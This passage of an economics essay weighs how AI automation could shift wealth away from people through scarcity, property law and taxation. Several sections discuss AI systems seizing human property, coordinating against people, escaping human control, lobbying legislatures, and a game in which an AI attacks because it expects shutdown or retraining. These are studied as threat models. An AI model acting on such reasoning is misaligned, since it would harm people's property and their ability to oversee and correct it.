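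Suppose the human economy produces $100 of goods a year and buys $10 of electricity to do it. If demand from the AI economy makes electricity four times as expensive, people pay $40 for the same amount and have $60 left instead of $90. If they own the power stations, the higher price costs them nothing overall, and they also profit from what they sell to the AI economy. People can therefore lose from an AI boom they take no part in, but only to the extent that they are net buyers of the resources it uses.

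### How scarce land and energy are now

On common estimates, owners of land and other natural resources receive only about 5% of world income. Korinek's formula shows how much crowding that share implies. The table gives the effect of a thousandfold increase in the total workforce, nearly all of it machines, with no improvement in technology.

| Share of income earned by the fixed resource | Human wage | Rent per acre |
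|---|---|---|
| 5% | 29% lower | about 710 times higher |
| 20% | 75% lower | about 250 times higher |
| 50% | 97% lower | about 32 times higher |

At 5%, even a thousandfold increase lowers wages by less than a third, and modest technical progress would offset that loss. This gives good reason to doubt that scarcity alone will push wages below subsistence within 20 years, though Barnett's forecast also allows for a shortage of factories, railways and other equipment that is slow to build.

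In the last column, however, the rent on an acre rises a thousandfold relative to the wage in every row. If feeding someone takes an acre of cropland that rents for $160 a year, the same acre would cost over $110,000 a year in the first row. The 5% figure is therefore reassuring about goods in general, but not about anything that needs a lot of land. Whether people could afford food would depend largely on whether farmers, or factories that make food, could manage with far less land.

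Some local prices are already under pressure. PJM runs the electricity market for all or part of 13 US states and Washington, D.C. The price that power stations there receive for promising to be available rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to about $270 for 2025–26. The market's independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the second year's cost to existing and planned data centres, or roughly $140 per person in the region.

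Data centres don't always make electricity more expensive. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported in 2025 that US states with faster growth in demand had tended to have smaller price rises since 2019, because more customers were sharing the fixed cost of the grid. Prices jump when demand grows faster than the capacity of power stations and lines, which take years to build but aren't in fixed supply.

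Land prices show something similar. Developers have paid over $2 million an acre in Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, while Trammell and Patel found pasture in Montana for under $1,000 an acre. The world has plenty of land for servers, so buyers in Virginia are paying for planning permission, fibre-optic cables and a connection to the grid.

Data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency. If their use doubled every five years, it would take about 30 years to match everything the world used in 2024. The ultimate limit is the sunlight that reaches the Earth, which carries roughly 9,000 times as much energy as people use. If energy use grew by 18% a year, the rate that output reaches in Korinek and Suh's baseline case, it would equal all of that sunlight in about 55 years, compared with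 about 300 years at 3% growth. Solar panels would compete with farms for land long before then, and Trammell and Patel accept that land could become much more valuable if people start filling the world with panels and robot factories.

### What would make scarcity bind

Land or energy would make people generally poorer only if its share of income rose far above 5%. That could happen if AI systems needed ever more of it and had no substitute, so that its price rose faster than users could cut their use. New technology would also have to stop providing ways around the shortage. Barnett expects this eventually, when innovation approaches its physical limits, but thinks those limits are still far off.

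People would become poorer in absolute terms only if they also owned too little of the scarce resource to live on the income from it. They now own all of it, directly or through companies and governments, so a shortage would mainly move income from tenants to landowners. A shortage would hurt humanity as a whole only after AI systems had bought a large part of the land and energy supply.

Some people could become poorer in absolute terms much earlier. The quarter of Americans without any net wealth would have nothing to live on if their wages disappeared, no matter how cheap land and electricity were. Barnett's comparison with retirees applies to them only if someone else pays their pension.

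## Whether property law would last

People who live on assets instead of wages depend on courts to enforce their ownership. *Capital in the 22nd Century* assumes that courts will do so, and several critics found this assumption the least believable part of the essay. Their objections contain three separate claims.

One argument that property law would not last is that powerful AI systems would ignore it. In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, who likens a human property claim to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, objects more mildly that ownership has not held up through changes of this size in the past.

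AI systems could obey the law and still end up with everything. Mowshowitz expects this if they are allowed to own capital. Kulveit ridicules the belief that private property "will always be sacred and human", a belief that assumes both that the law will last and that the owners will stay human. In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, Kulveit blames this belief on economists' habit of changing the numbers in their models while keeping the structure of society the same.

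The last claim is that voters would rewrite the law first. Mowshowitz expects that if democracies keep real control over capital, they will redistribute massively, including by taxing or confiscating extreme fortunes. In *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson finds it odd that AI this capable would still obey property law "as commonly understood in 2025". In the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Thompson thinks it more realistic that AI would escape human control. If it doesn't, he expects abundance to change what people understand by property.

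These forecasts conflict with each other. If AI systems seize what they want, licence fees and rates of return hardly matter. If voters confiscate the largest fortunes, property stops flowing to AI owners. A slow lawful transfer also requires property law to last a very long time. If the law had a 1% chance each year of breaking down or changing beyond recognition, it would have about a 21% chance of lasting the 153 years that the second group needed to catch up in the earlier example with equal returns. It would have a 92% chance of lasting the roughly eight years that people took to lose their majority in the earlier example where half of all new returns leaked to AI systems.

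### Why AI systems might defend property

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that AI systems that own property would have a selfish reason to leave human property alone. Assadi asks why the rest of the United States doesn't expropriate Alaska, whose total wealth, excluding federal property, is roughly $1 trillion, or about $3,000 for each American outside the state. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would win any war that followed.

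Sympathy partly explains why people don't seize the property of one group among them, but Assadi thinks the main reason is fear. Everyone else would wonder whether they were next, and people who expect to lose what they build stop building. AI systems that robbed humanity would come to fear one another in the same way.

The temptation for AI systems to seize people's property depends on how much people own. If AI systems own 90% of all wealth and seize the other 10%, they gain only if the panic and fighting destroy less than 10% of the total. If people own half, AI systems could destroy nearly half of all wealth and still gain. By this logic, people are safest when they own little and most at risk when they own a lot but contribute little. Mowshowitz expects trouble in that second situation. If people don't lose their wealth fast enough, AI systems might coordinate to take it while respecting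 each other's property, as has often happened to groups that were rich but had lost their power.

Assadi's main historical evidence is War Communism, the Bolsheviks' attempt between 1918 and 1921 to nationalise industry and abolish private trade. In the AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi says that industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40%, and the populations of Moscow and Petrograd by almost 60%. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the policy wasn't the only cause. A bigger problem with the comparison is that the Bolsheviks took property from people whose work the economy needed. Peasants who expected soldiers to take the harvest could plant less, but people whose labour AI had replaced would have no work to withhold if their property were taken.

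Daniel Filan, the interviewer, makes a similar objection. Assadi replies that AI systems will become obsolete too. An older system might have savings but no useful work left, just as people would. Younger systems would expect to be treated, once obsolete, the way the strongest AI systems had treated humans.

Filan then imagines AI systems that are the best possible and so never become obsolete. They do 60% of the work, and weaker systems do the rest. Assadi answers that the weaker systems might strike or demand higher wages if the strongest robbed humanity. Filan points out that the strongest could destroy them and run copies of themselves on the same computers, which no human conqueror could do. Assadi replies that the weaker systems could wreck those computers first. Small models might also always suit simple, repetitive work, so the strongest systems would have to build new ones to replace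 those they destroyed.

All this assumes that AI workers have savings to protect. If copying drives their wages down to the cost of computing, as Davidson and Hanson argue, most of them would own nothing and have little reason to defend anyone's property. Only the few that earned rents or received gifts would have a stake in the law.

### When the fear of being next would fail

Assadi accepts that this fear works only under certain conditions. Property law is a focal point, meaning an arrangement that each party sticks to because it expects the others to. AI systems could settle on a different one, such as granting property rights only to a single dominant AI, to systems with superhuman skill at coordination, or to AI systems in general.

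A single dominant AI would have nobody to frighten by seizing property and no need for anyone else's work. It could emerge if AI improved its own software so quickly that one system left everybody else behind. Assadi puts the chance of such a software explosion at 5% to 10%, partly because the AI would be limited to the chips it already had and would have to generate all its own data. Otherwise, Assadi expects AI systems to spend years working alongside people and to become dependent on human property law. Some of the evidence for this goes out of date quickly, such as the fact that the best models still struggled to book a flight in January 2026.

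AI systems that could coordinate perfectly wouldn't need property law either, since they could agree to rob people but not each other. Assadi doubts they will coordinate that well. Even fully rational parties can fail to reach a deal because they hide their capabilities or can't commit to keeping it. AI systems might inspect each other's weights, but neural networks are opaque even to themselves. They might jointly build a "treaty bot" to enforce an agreement, but one party could hide a back door in it.

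However, AI systems could exclude people without coordinating perfectly, as long as they expected one another to follow a simple rule such as "take from humans but not from AI systems". Assadi answers that a large gap in sophistication rarely leads to robbery within a shared legal system. For example, Amazon doesn't take the cart of a man selling ice cream on a beach, though it is far better organised than he is. Assadi also thinks that denying AI systems rights would make the division between them and people more dangerous, because slave revolts have often led to massacres of free people.

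Filan worries that one act of expropriation could start a chain reaction by giving everyone else less reason to hold back. As an illustration, Filan gives each AI system a 0.5% chance of attempting expropriation. With 200 independent systems, the chance that at least one would try is 63%. Assadi agrees that this is somewhat concerning but suggests that the others might police such attempts, since they would all suffer if the property system collapsed.

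Assadi puts the chance of human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5% to 10% even if AI systems get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. Assadi also expects AI systems to control most property almost regardless of what people do, because AI systems will earn more than people and invest what they earn. So if the argument is right, giving AI systems property rights would protect what people own but not their share of all property.

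### Salib and Goldstein's game

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein make a similar proposal in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, but argue for it differently. They treat people and AI systems as two players in a game, each of which can attack the other or ignore it. For people, attacking includes switching an AI off or retraining it to have different goals, both of which its owner may legally do today.

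| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI ignores people | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

People and the AI would both be better off if neither attacked, but they face a prisoner's dilemma. If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If people leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. The AI therefore attacks in either case, and people reason the same way, so each side ends up with 1,000. Threatening the AI with legal penalties doesn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down.

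A law against deleting AI systems could solve the problem only if there were enough to divide between people and the AI, and people could repeal it whenever they liked. Suppose people could still make an AI work for them but had to treat it better, so that it got 1,500 and they got 3,500. The AI would do better by obeying than by fighting, and people would do better by exploiting it than by ignoring it. The arrangement works only if the AI gets more than 1,000 and people get more than 3,000, so there must be more than 4,000 to divide. If attacking an unresisting opponent were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division would work.

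Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. An AI might then design a vaccine in return for computing time. In their model, each side gains 3 from a trade. If one side breaks the contract, it has to pay damages and both end up with 2. An attack could gain a side 5,000, but it would end the game. If the two sides keep trading instead, each will have earned 5,001 after 1,667 trades.

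The paper says that discounting, or valuing later gains less than earlier ones, would generally just raise the number of trades needed. That is true only if the discount is very small. If each trade is worth a fraction d less than the one before, an endless series of them is worth 3/d, which exceeds 5,000 only when d is below 0.06%. The players could therefore discount the future by up to about 20% a year if they traded daily, but by less than 0.06% a year if they traded annually. The payoffs are illustrative, but the result depends on trade being frequent or valuable enough to outweigh a single large theft.

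Contract rights don't entirely remove the danger. If one side expects the other to attack, its best response is still to attack, so both sides could still end up attacking. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Salib and Goldstein think a law granting these rights would help partly by signalling that people intend to cooperate.

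### What people would need to offer

Cooperation in this game also requires that neither side can foresee the last trade. If both knew which one it would be, the AI would attack just before it, people would attack before that, and by the same reasoning the fighting would begin at the start. This is a serious problem if people can foresee when they will have nothing useful left to sell.

Salib and Goldstein accept that once people have nothing to trade, an AI's best strategy is again to seize their property. People could sell land and other resources for a while, but once the AI systems had bought what they could use, peace would depend on human labour.

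Whether human labour kept its value would depend on which resources AI systems lacked. An AI that lacked chips could hire people to look after its servers, since people don't need chips to live. An AI that lacked electricity would do the maintenance itself, because that would take less energy than keeping a person alive. It would also have a strong reason to take over the power stations. Assadi's argument doesn't assume that human labour has any value, so it is more useful for analysing full automation, but it depends on AI systems fearing each other.

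Peace wouldn't necessarily protect the human share of wealth either. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a war that would destroy 20% of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than 40%. If the AI side instead has a 95% chance of winning, it can expect 76% and people 4%, so a peaceful settlement could leave people with anything between 4% and 24%. AI systems could then get most of the world's property by negotiating, without breaking any law.

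### Changing the law instead of breaking it

An AI can lawfully persuade a legislature to change the tax code, though someone may lose as much from the change as they would if an AI illegally emptied their bank account.

In the earlier example, the landowner and the tenant each received $81,600 a year in dividends after 36 years, when the land cost $81,500 a year to rent. If companies run by AI systems persuaded the government to tax land at its full rental value, the landowner would owe $81,500 a year and be as poor as the tenant, despite still holding the deed. But if the government shared the revenue equally among residents, the same tax could rescue the tenant. The outcome depends on who controls the legislature and whom legislators have reason to please.

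A state that bars AI systems from owning property can later repeal the ban, and AI systems could try to influence its legislature even without a vote. *Consider granting AIs freedom* suggests that they might seek more freedom by persuading people to let them own property, sign contracts and bring legal claims. A 2010 Supreme Court ruling lets companies in the United States spend unlimited sums on independent political advertising, so an AI that ran a company could fund such advertising through it.

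Salib and Goldstein would make AI property rights conditional on a duty not to buy political influence or weapons. They would base the penalty for a violation on how much it helped the AI gain power, because it might do no immediate harm. This seems sensible but would be hard to enforce. Regulators would have to work out whether a company's donation served its human shareholders or its AI manager, and the people writing the rule might be receiving the donations.

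The law could also change in the other direction. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that governments could tax AI systems so heavily that the systems' property rights became trivial. They think this is avoidable, because few governments tax foreign companies or immigrants who can't vote that heavily. Doing so would destroy the benefits of trading with them. If AI systems came to dominate politics, people who had stopped producing anything would lack this protection.

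It is uncertain how long voters could keep control. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that states will serve their citizens as well once states no longer need their citizens' work, and Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* agrees. Existing democracies might carry on for a while, but the essay suggests there could be less redistribution than there is now. Even so, a very rich world might need only a tiny amount of redistribution, together with private charity, to keep the poor comfortable.

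This leaves a period in which voters have a reason to change the law and the power to do it, but they may not agree in time. A household with a large pension fund has reason to oppose confiscation, and losses that build up over decades may not look urgent until the owners of AI have much more influence.

### How Native Americans lost land through sales

Assadi uses American history to argue that total expropriation is rare and usually irrational. Thomas Jefferson hoped that Native American tribes would adopt modern farming and then give up most of their land, perhaps nine tenths, in return for ploughs and training. On AXRP, Assadi calls this a "semi-coerced sale". Andrew Jackson's government instead forced the Cherokee and other tribes off their land in the 1830s. Assadi thinks this was a mistake even from the government's own selfish point of view, because it taught tribes farther west not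 to trust the United States.

The later General Allotment Act of 1887, also known as the Dawes Act, is a better test of what happens when lawful sales and unequal law are combined. It let the president divide reservations into private plots, typically 160 acres for the head of a family. The government held each plot in trust for 25 years, during which the owner couldn't freely sell it and states couldn't tax it. The government could buy the remaining "surplus" land and open it to settlers.

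Native Americans held about 138 million acres in 1887 and about 48 million in 1934, when Congress ended the policy. This was a loss of 65%, an average of about 2.2% a year. Roughly 60 million of the lost acres were surplus land. Individual owners lost most of the rest through sales, unpaid taxes and foreclosed mortgages.

Congress and the courts changed the rules along the way. A treaty of 1867 had promised the Kiowa, Comanche and Apache that they would lose no more of their shared reservation unless three quarters of the adult men signed. In 1900, Congress opened the reservation to settlers under an agreement that opponents said lacked enough valid signatures. The Supreme Court ruled in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903) that Congress could override the treaty. In 1906, Congress allowed officials to end the trust early for owners they considered "competent", which made the land taxable and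 easy to sell. From 1917, officials ended trusts early on a large scale, often for owners who hadn't asked them to.

Historians doubt that many of these transfers were freely chosen. Stuart Banner, in *How the Indians Lost Their Land* (2005), places most transfers of Native American land somewhere between conquest and contract. Buyers usually paid, but white Americans had the power to set the rules of sale. Janet McDonnell, in *The Dispossession of the American Indian* (1991), emphasises the part played by federal officials who issued unrestricted titles to owners unprepared for taxes and debt. In *And Still the Waters Run* (1940), Angie Debo documented outright fraud in Oklahoma, where court-appointed guardians profited from the land of Native American children. (Congress had divided much of that land under separate laws.)

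Some owners did want to sell. But someone who sells a farm to pay a tax due next month, under a law they had no part in making, has consented only in a narrow sense. A household that sells shares to buy food after losing its wages is in a similar position, even if it gets the full market price.

The case counts against Assadi's argument because settlers and investors didn't conclude that they would lose their property next. Property outside the reservations stayed fairly secure and the American economy grew enormously over those 47 years, because everyone could see which group the special rules applied to. AI systems could tell themselves apart from people at least as easily. The owners who lost their land also held American titles, which put them in the same property system as the buyers, one of the conditions Assadi relies on.

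The main difference is who wrote the laws. Many Native Americans couldn't vote until Congress made all of them citizens in 1924, and some states kept them from voting long after. People today still elect the legislatures that would decide what AI systems may own. They would do better to use that power early, because repealing a bad law doesn't undo the sales made under it. When Congress ended allotment in 1934, most of the lost land stayed with its new owners.

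## Taxes and ownership rules that would change the result

A legislature could preserve a human share of the world's wealth, while still letting AI systems get richer, by taxing them a little each year and paying the money to people. In the earlier example with equal returns, people consumed 3% of their wealth a year, a second group consumed nothing, and the human share fell towards zero. A yearly tax of 1% on the second group's wealth, paid to people, would stop that fall at one third.

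### How large the tax would have to be

Let r be the return both groups earn, c the fraction of their wealth that people consume each year, and t the tax rate. The second group's wealth, A, grows at r − t. People's wealth, H, grows at r − c plus the tax payment, which adds tA/H. The shares stop changing when both groups grow at the same rate:

r − t = r − c + tA/H

The return cancels, which leaves A/H = (c − t)/t, and therefore

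human share = H/(H + A) = t/c

The share settles there because the less people own, the more the payment matters. This holds as long as t is below c. In the table, people start with 99% of all wealth, the return is 10% and the spending rate is 3%.

| Yearly tax | Human share after 150 years | Share it settles at | Eventual yearly growth of human wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 52% | 0% | 7% |
| 0.5% | 72% | 17% | 9.5% |
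| 1% | 84% | 33% | 9% |
| 2% | 96% | 67% | 8% |
| 3% | 99% | 100% | 7% |

A 1% tax leaves people with half the share that a 2% tax would, but their wealth eventually grows faster because the total grows faster.

This is an illustration, and small changes in its assumptions can greatly change the result. If the second group earns d percentage points more than people do, the human share settles at t/(c + d), so a two-point advantage lowers it from 33% to 20%. Tax avoidance has a larger effect. If a single AI owner escapes the tax altogether, its wealth grows at 10% while everyone else's eventually grows at 9%, so it ends up with nearly all the wealth.

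The derivation also assumes that people add the payments to their savings. If they spend half of each payment as soon as it arrives, their share settles at 20%. If they spend all of it, their share still falls to zero, but more slowly.

### Cash payments or shares

How much people save depends partly on what the government gives them. A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. Universal basic capital (UBC) gives everyone a stake in companies and the income from that stake. Growiec and colleagues compare the main proposals for redistributing income from AI and note that no country has a permanent UBI.

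They argue that UBC works only if people can't sell or accumulate the stakes. The household in the opening example sold all its shares to pay its bills, and it would probably do the same with shares from the government.

UBC also grows with the economy automatically, whereas a legislature has to keep raising a UBI. If a UBI starts at 20% of output and rises by 3% a year while output grows by 10%, it will be less than 3% of output after 30 years. Growiec and colleagues expect capital owners to lobby for this kind of slow increase.

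UBC doesn't guarantee a constant share of wealth. If a public fund starts with half of all capital and pays out 3% of its value each year, while the other owners reinvest everything, the fund holds about 18% after 50 years. At a 10% return, the payments still grow by about 7% a year, so people get richer even as their share shrinks. To keep its half, the fund would have to pay out nothing or receive new shares every year.

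The next table summarises what Growiec and colleagues expect in the long run under full automation if people still control the AI. The last column instead shows whether each policy would take anything from an AI that owns property but buys no consumer goods.

| Policy | Ownership of capital | Income inequality among people | Reaches such an AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBC | More equal | Lower | Only if its companies must give up shares |
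| Tax on capital or computers, paid out as UBI | Unchanged | Lower | Yes |
| Permits to build computers and robots, revenue paid out as UBI | Unchanged | Lower | Yes, when it builds |
| Tax on land or energy, paid out as UBI | Unchanged | Somewhat lower | Yes, on what it owns or uses |
| Tax on consumption, paid out as UBI | Unchanged | Somewhat lower | No |
| Tax on AI use, paid out as UBI | Unchanged | Unchanged | Not if business use is exempt |

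The differences follow from the survey's prediction that physical capital, including chips and robots, will eventually earn nearly all income.

### Taxing consumption or taxing capital

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, begin with an economy in which labour matters less and less but people still do most of the consuming. Governments can't live on wage taxes there. In the model, the most that a labour tax can raise, as a fraction of output, is

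(1 − α)/(1 + ε(1 − α))

where α is capital's share of income and ε measures how much less people work when the tax rises. With ε at 0.5, the limit is 46% of output when capital receives 40% of income, and under 10% when capital receives 90%.

Korinek and Lockwood would rely on consumption taxes instead, because they don't penalise saving. Suppose someone has $100 that would double in ten years. With a 25% sales tax, the $100 buys $80 of goods now or $160 of goods later, so waiting still doubles what the person can buy. A 20% tax on investment income would leave $180 instead of $200, which would make waiting less worthwhile.

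In the model without labour, a government could bring people's consumption as close to equal as it liked by setting a high enough consumption tax and sharing out the revenue. A real government that tried this would face tax evasion and people producing more at home. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that an ordinary consumption tax of about 37.5% could replace all current US taxes.

Marginal Revolution's *Taxation in a strong AI world* (2026) quotes the economist Tom Holden, who argues that capital taxes will become less desirable as labour's share of income falls. Today these taxes make the economy smaller than it would otherwise be but don't permanently slow its growth, because the supply of workers and technology limits growth. Once machines can build more machines, growth depends on how much people reinvest. If a tax cuts growth from 10% a year to 8%, the economy is 47 times its initial size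 after 50 years instead of 117 times.

Trammell and Patel agree that taxing capital will harm growth more than it does now, but they would tax it anyway. In a note they added in January 2026, they accept that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid back in equal amounts, avoids this harm in a simple model of full automation, but they object that it still lets a few people end up owning all the capital.

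Holden thinks inequality of consumption is what matters, so a billionaire who never spends the money is not much of a problem. Trammell and Patel worry about the power that comes with ownership. Mowshowitz sides with Holden on living standards but agrees that people have good reason to fear the political power of great wealth. If that fear is right, a consumption tax leaves in place the more dangerous inequality, which is inequality of wealth.

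The argument for a consumption tax is weakest when an AI system owns the capital. In the worked example, the second group buys nothing that the tax covers, so it would never pay, and the human share would fall to zero as before. Marginal Revolution suggests taxing good homes, yachts, paintings and health care. Mowshowitz points out that all such taxes fall on people, not AI systems.

### How much to take from AI systems that own everything

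Korinek and Lockwood then consider an economy in which an AI owns all the capital and people live entirely on what the government takes from the AI. They compare this to harvesting a tree, where cutting more now leaves less to grow.

Suppose the AI has $120 at the end of each year for every $100 it had at the start, after spending some on its own goals. A 4% tax on the year-end total gives people $4.80 in the first year and lets the payments grow by about 15% a year. A 10% tax gives them $12 in the first year but slows growth to 8%. After about 14 years, the lower tax pays more each year.

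In the simplest version of the model, the best tax rate equals people's discount rate, which Korinek and Lockwood put at about 4%. The best tax rate doesn't depend on how productive the AI is or how much it spends on itself. If people care more about steady consumption, the best rate is higher, because they expect to be richer later and so should take more now. In one such case with this growth rate, it is about 11%.

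People in this model never own anything, but they can consume more every year. A tax can therefore be best for their living standards without preserving any of their share of wealth.

Governments could build on their existing corporate taxes. But companies can usually deduct depreciation and interest, which exempts much of the ordinary return on investment. Korinek and Lockwood's harvesting tax would have to fall on that return too.

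### Taxes on AI use, land and inheritances

A token tax is a charge on the text that an AI model processes. In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose collecting it where customers use the model, so a country with no AI companies could still raise money. At a 10% rate, an AI company that billed a customer $1 would owe the government 10 cents. Cloud providers would check the token counts, because AI companies could misreport them.

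Irwin and colleagues would exempt business use from a token tax to avoid discouraging investment, so the British insurer in Wossnig's simulation would pay no token tax on the AI that handles its claims. The tax would also miss customers who run open-weight models at home, since they have no bill to tax. Growiec and colleagues expect token taxes to become useless as income shifts from software to hardware, but that depends on competition. If one company can charge a licence fee indefinitely, as in Wossnig's simulation, a tax on that fee would remain useful.

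A tax on computers also reaches business use, but it makes AI more expensive. In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, Albrecht compares it to taxing ladders to protect people who climb coconut trees with their bare hands. Albrecht would make ladders cheap and tax the coconuts, which stand for the output. Korinek and Lockwood mostly agree as long as people are the main consumers, but they would tax computers once AI systems keep most of the output.

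Growiec and colleagues discuss a proposal by Larsen and colleagues to make companies buy permits before they build computers or robots. Governments would cap the number of permits, auction them and pay the revenue to citizens. Evasion would be harder because companies would pay before they had the machines or any profits from them to hide.

Land is harder still to hide, and taxing it doesn't reduce the supply. But nobody will want to own a plot that rents for $10,000 a year if the tax on it is $11,000. As Trammell and Patel point out, taxes on natural resources therefore can't raise more than those resources earn, which is now about 5% of income. The United States collects about 25% of its output in tax. A land tax could pay for much more if land became scarce, which is also when people without land would need the money most.

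Trammell and Patel particularly favour taxing large inheritances and subsidising small ones, perhaps with a payment to every newborn. About half of what people leave behind is money they had expected to spend before they died, so an inheritance tax should discourage saving less than other capital taxes do. A 40% tax once every 30 years slows the growth of a fortune about as much as a yearly tax of 1.7%. That equivalent yearly rate would halve if owners lived twice as long, and an AI system that never died would never owe the tax.

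### Rules about spending and ownership

Governments could also require large owners to spend more, since shares of wealth stay constant when everyone earns the same return and spends the same fraction of their wealth. Trammell and Patel suggest a minimum spending rate for this reason, but concede that it amounts to a clumsy 100% tax on saving above a limit.

Mowshowitz objects that nobody can define spending well enough for such a rule and that the rule would encourage enormous waste. An AI system with no use for consumer goods could comply by buying things and destroying them. It could also call its research "spending" and keep getting richer.

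Trammell and Patel also consider a maximum spending rate for people with little wealth, to stop them from using up assets that they and their heirs can never replace. A 5% limit would have let the opening household spend only $15,000 of its $300,000 in the first year, so it would have needed other income to pay its bills.

If the second group consisted of AI systems, an effective ban on AI systems owning property would remove it, but the ban would not affect people who own AI. Syed, Akarma and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots*, propose registering every large AI agent and robot to a legal owner, who would owe any tax on its work. This would help tax collectors find someone to bill, but the registered owner could still be a company that people own and an AI system controls.

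### Capital that moves abroad

A country that taxes capital gives investors a reason to invest elsewhere. They don't have to move their existing machines, because they can build new ones abroad. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal capital in two countries who puts all new investment into the one with lower taxes. That country ends up with twice as much of the investor's capital as the other in around a decade at a 5% return, or in less than a year at a 100% return.

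Full automation also makes moving production easier. A robot factory doesn't need a trained local workforce, so it could go almost anywhere, eventually including international waters or outer space. When equipment becomes obsolete quickly, its owner has to replace it sooner and can put the replacement in another country.

Governments could try to remedy this with an international agreement. They have forced tax havens to cooperate before. In 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from America unless they reported their American customers, and Switzerland gave up its traditional banking secrecy. Trammell and Patel doubt that such threats would keep working, because a haven that attracted most of the world's robot factories might soon have a larger economy than all the countries trying to punish it.

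Mowshowitz is more optimistic about what large countries could do together, since they can restrict the movement of capital and pressure smaller countries. A single US state is in a much weaker position. In January 2026, Mowshowitz opposed a proposed wealth tax in California, arguing that founders would take their companies elsewhere.

Countries could also base the charge on local sales, which companies can't move abroad. Growiec and colleagues describe a plan by Garman (2025) in which companies would contribute shares to a public fund according to their sales in the country. An AI company that put its servers abroad would still owe shares as long as it sold to local customers. This looks more practical than a worldwide tax on capital, but it would apply only to firms that sell to people or businesses in that country, and a self-contained AI economy would have little reason to sell to either.

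### Whether voters could still collect the tax

Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, asks why AI systems outside human control would allow anyone to tax them. The harvesting model doesn't address this question because it assumes that the government can collect taxes. Weinzierl sees little difficulty if people remain in charge. Most countries already tax dividends and corporate profits, partly because this makes the economic system seem more legitimate.

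Trammell and Patel argue that redistribution should get easier as long as democracy lasts, because governments would no longer need to reward hard work and voters are less likely to see inherited wealth as deserved than wages. They answer the objection that workers would lose their political power along with their jobs by arguing that the ability to cause destruction can also give people power.

A reader replied under their essay that biological weapons endanger people much more than a state that runs on machines. Such a state would also have reason to see a large, free population as a threat and to reduce it. This objection is strong, and even if it were wrong, a democracy that survived only because its citizens could cause a catastrophe would hardly be reassuring.

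Irwin and colleagues compare a government funded by AI taxes to an oil state that neglects its citizens. Their claim that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is overstated. Oil money has paid for extensive public services in both countries, but it has not given citizens much say in government. The comparison therefore suggests that people could keep their incomes and still lose control over them.

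Even a small tax could raise a lot for people. In the earlier example where people end up with $200 and AI systems with $1,800, a 1% tax on the AI systems' wealth raises $18 a year, a fifth of everything people owned at the start. Mowshowitz doubts that voters will be able to impose even that tax once they are no longer economically or militarily important.

### What governments and companies had proposed by late 2026

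The largest formal proposal in the United States is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the biggest AI companies, payable in shares, and put those shares in a national investment fund, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). The fund would pay dividends to the public and help finance housing and other needs, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

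The fund would hold about $7 trillion of shares, according to Sanders's office (cited in Cameron 2026, *Silicon Valley Socialism*), or roughly $20,000 for each American. If it paid out 3% a year, each person would get about $600 a year, far too little to replace a wage today. The payments would rise if the companies' profits did, but a one-time tax would give the public no stake in AI companies founded later, where Millidge expects much of the growth.

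A one-time tax on shares doesn't discourage investment if nobody expects it and everybody believes the government will never repeat it. Korinek and Lockwood note that governments struggle to make that promise credible, and that critics can call the tax expropriation. Investors who had just lost half their shares to such a tax might well expect another.

President Trump said on 5 June that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a "Public Wealth Fund", while Anthropic was not taking part. *US officials explore an AI dividend for American households* (Chen, 2026) reported that officials were considering using the proceeds to pay households. The government had already taken about 10% of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion in 2025, but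 it did not give citizens individual stakes.

*Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI might give shares away as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. A government that owns part of an AI company would lose money if it regulated the company strictly or let it fail. Cameron argues that Norway and Alaska are poor models for such a fund, because AI companies are very different from the industries that finance most national funds.

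None of these plans appears to have become law by early December 2026. *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, by Bearer-Friend and Polcz, quotes Sanders's complaint earlier in the year that Congress had not passed a single significant law on AI's effects. The US laws in force that bear most directly on AI ownership are the state bans on AI personhood, which raise no money.

Some tax specialists think special AI taxes are a mistake. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues for the usual principles of low rates, a broad base and no penalty on investment, and notes that American employers made about 63 million hires in 2025. The hiring figure is good evidence against taxing AI as though mass unemployment had already arrived, but it is little help in deciding what to do if wages collapse later.

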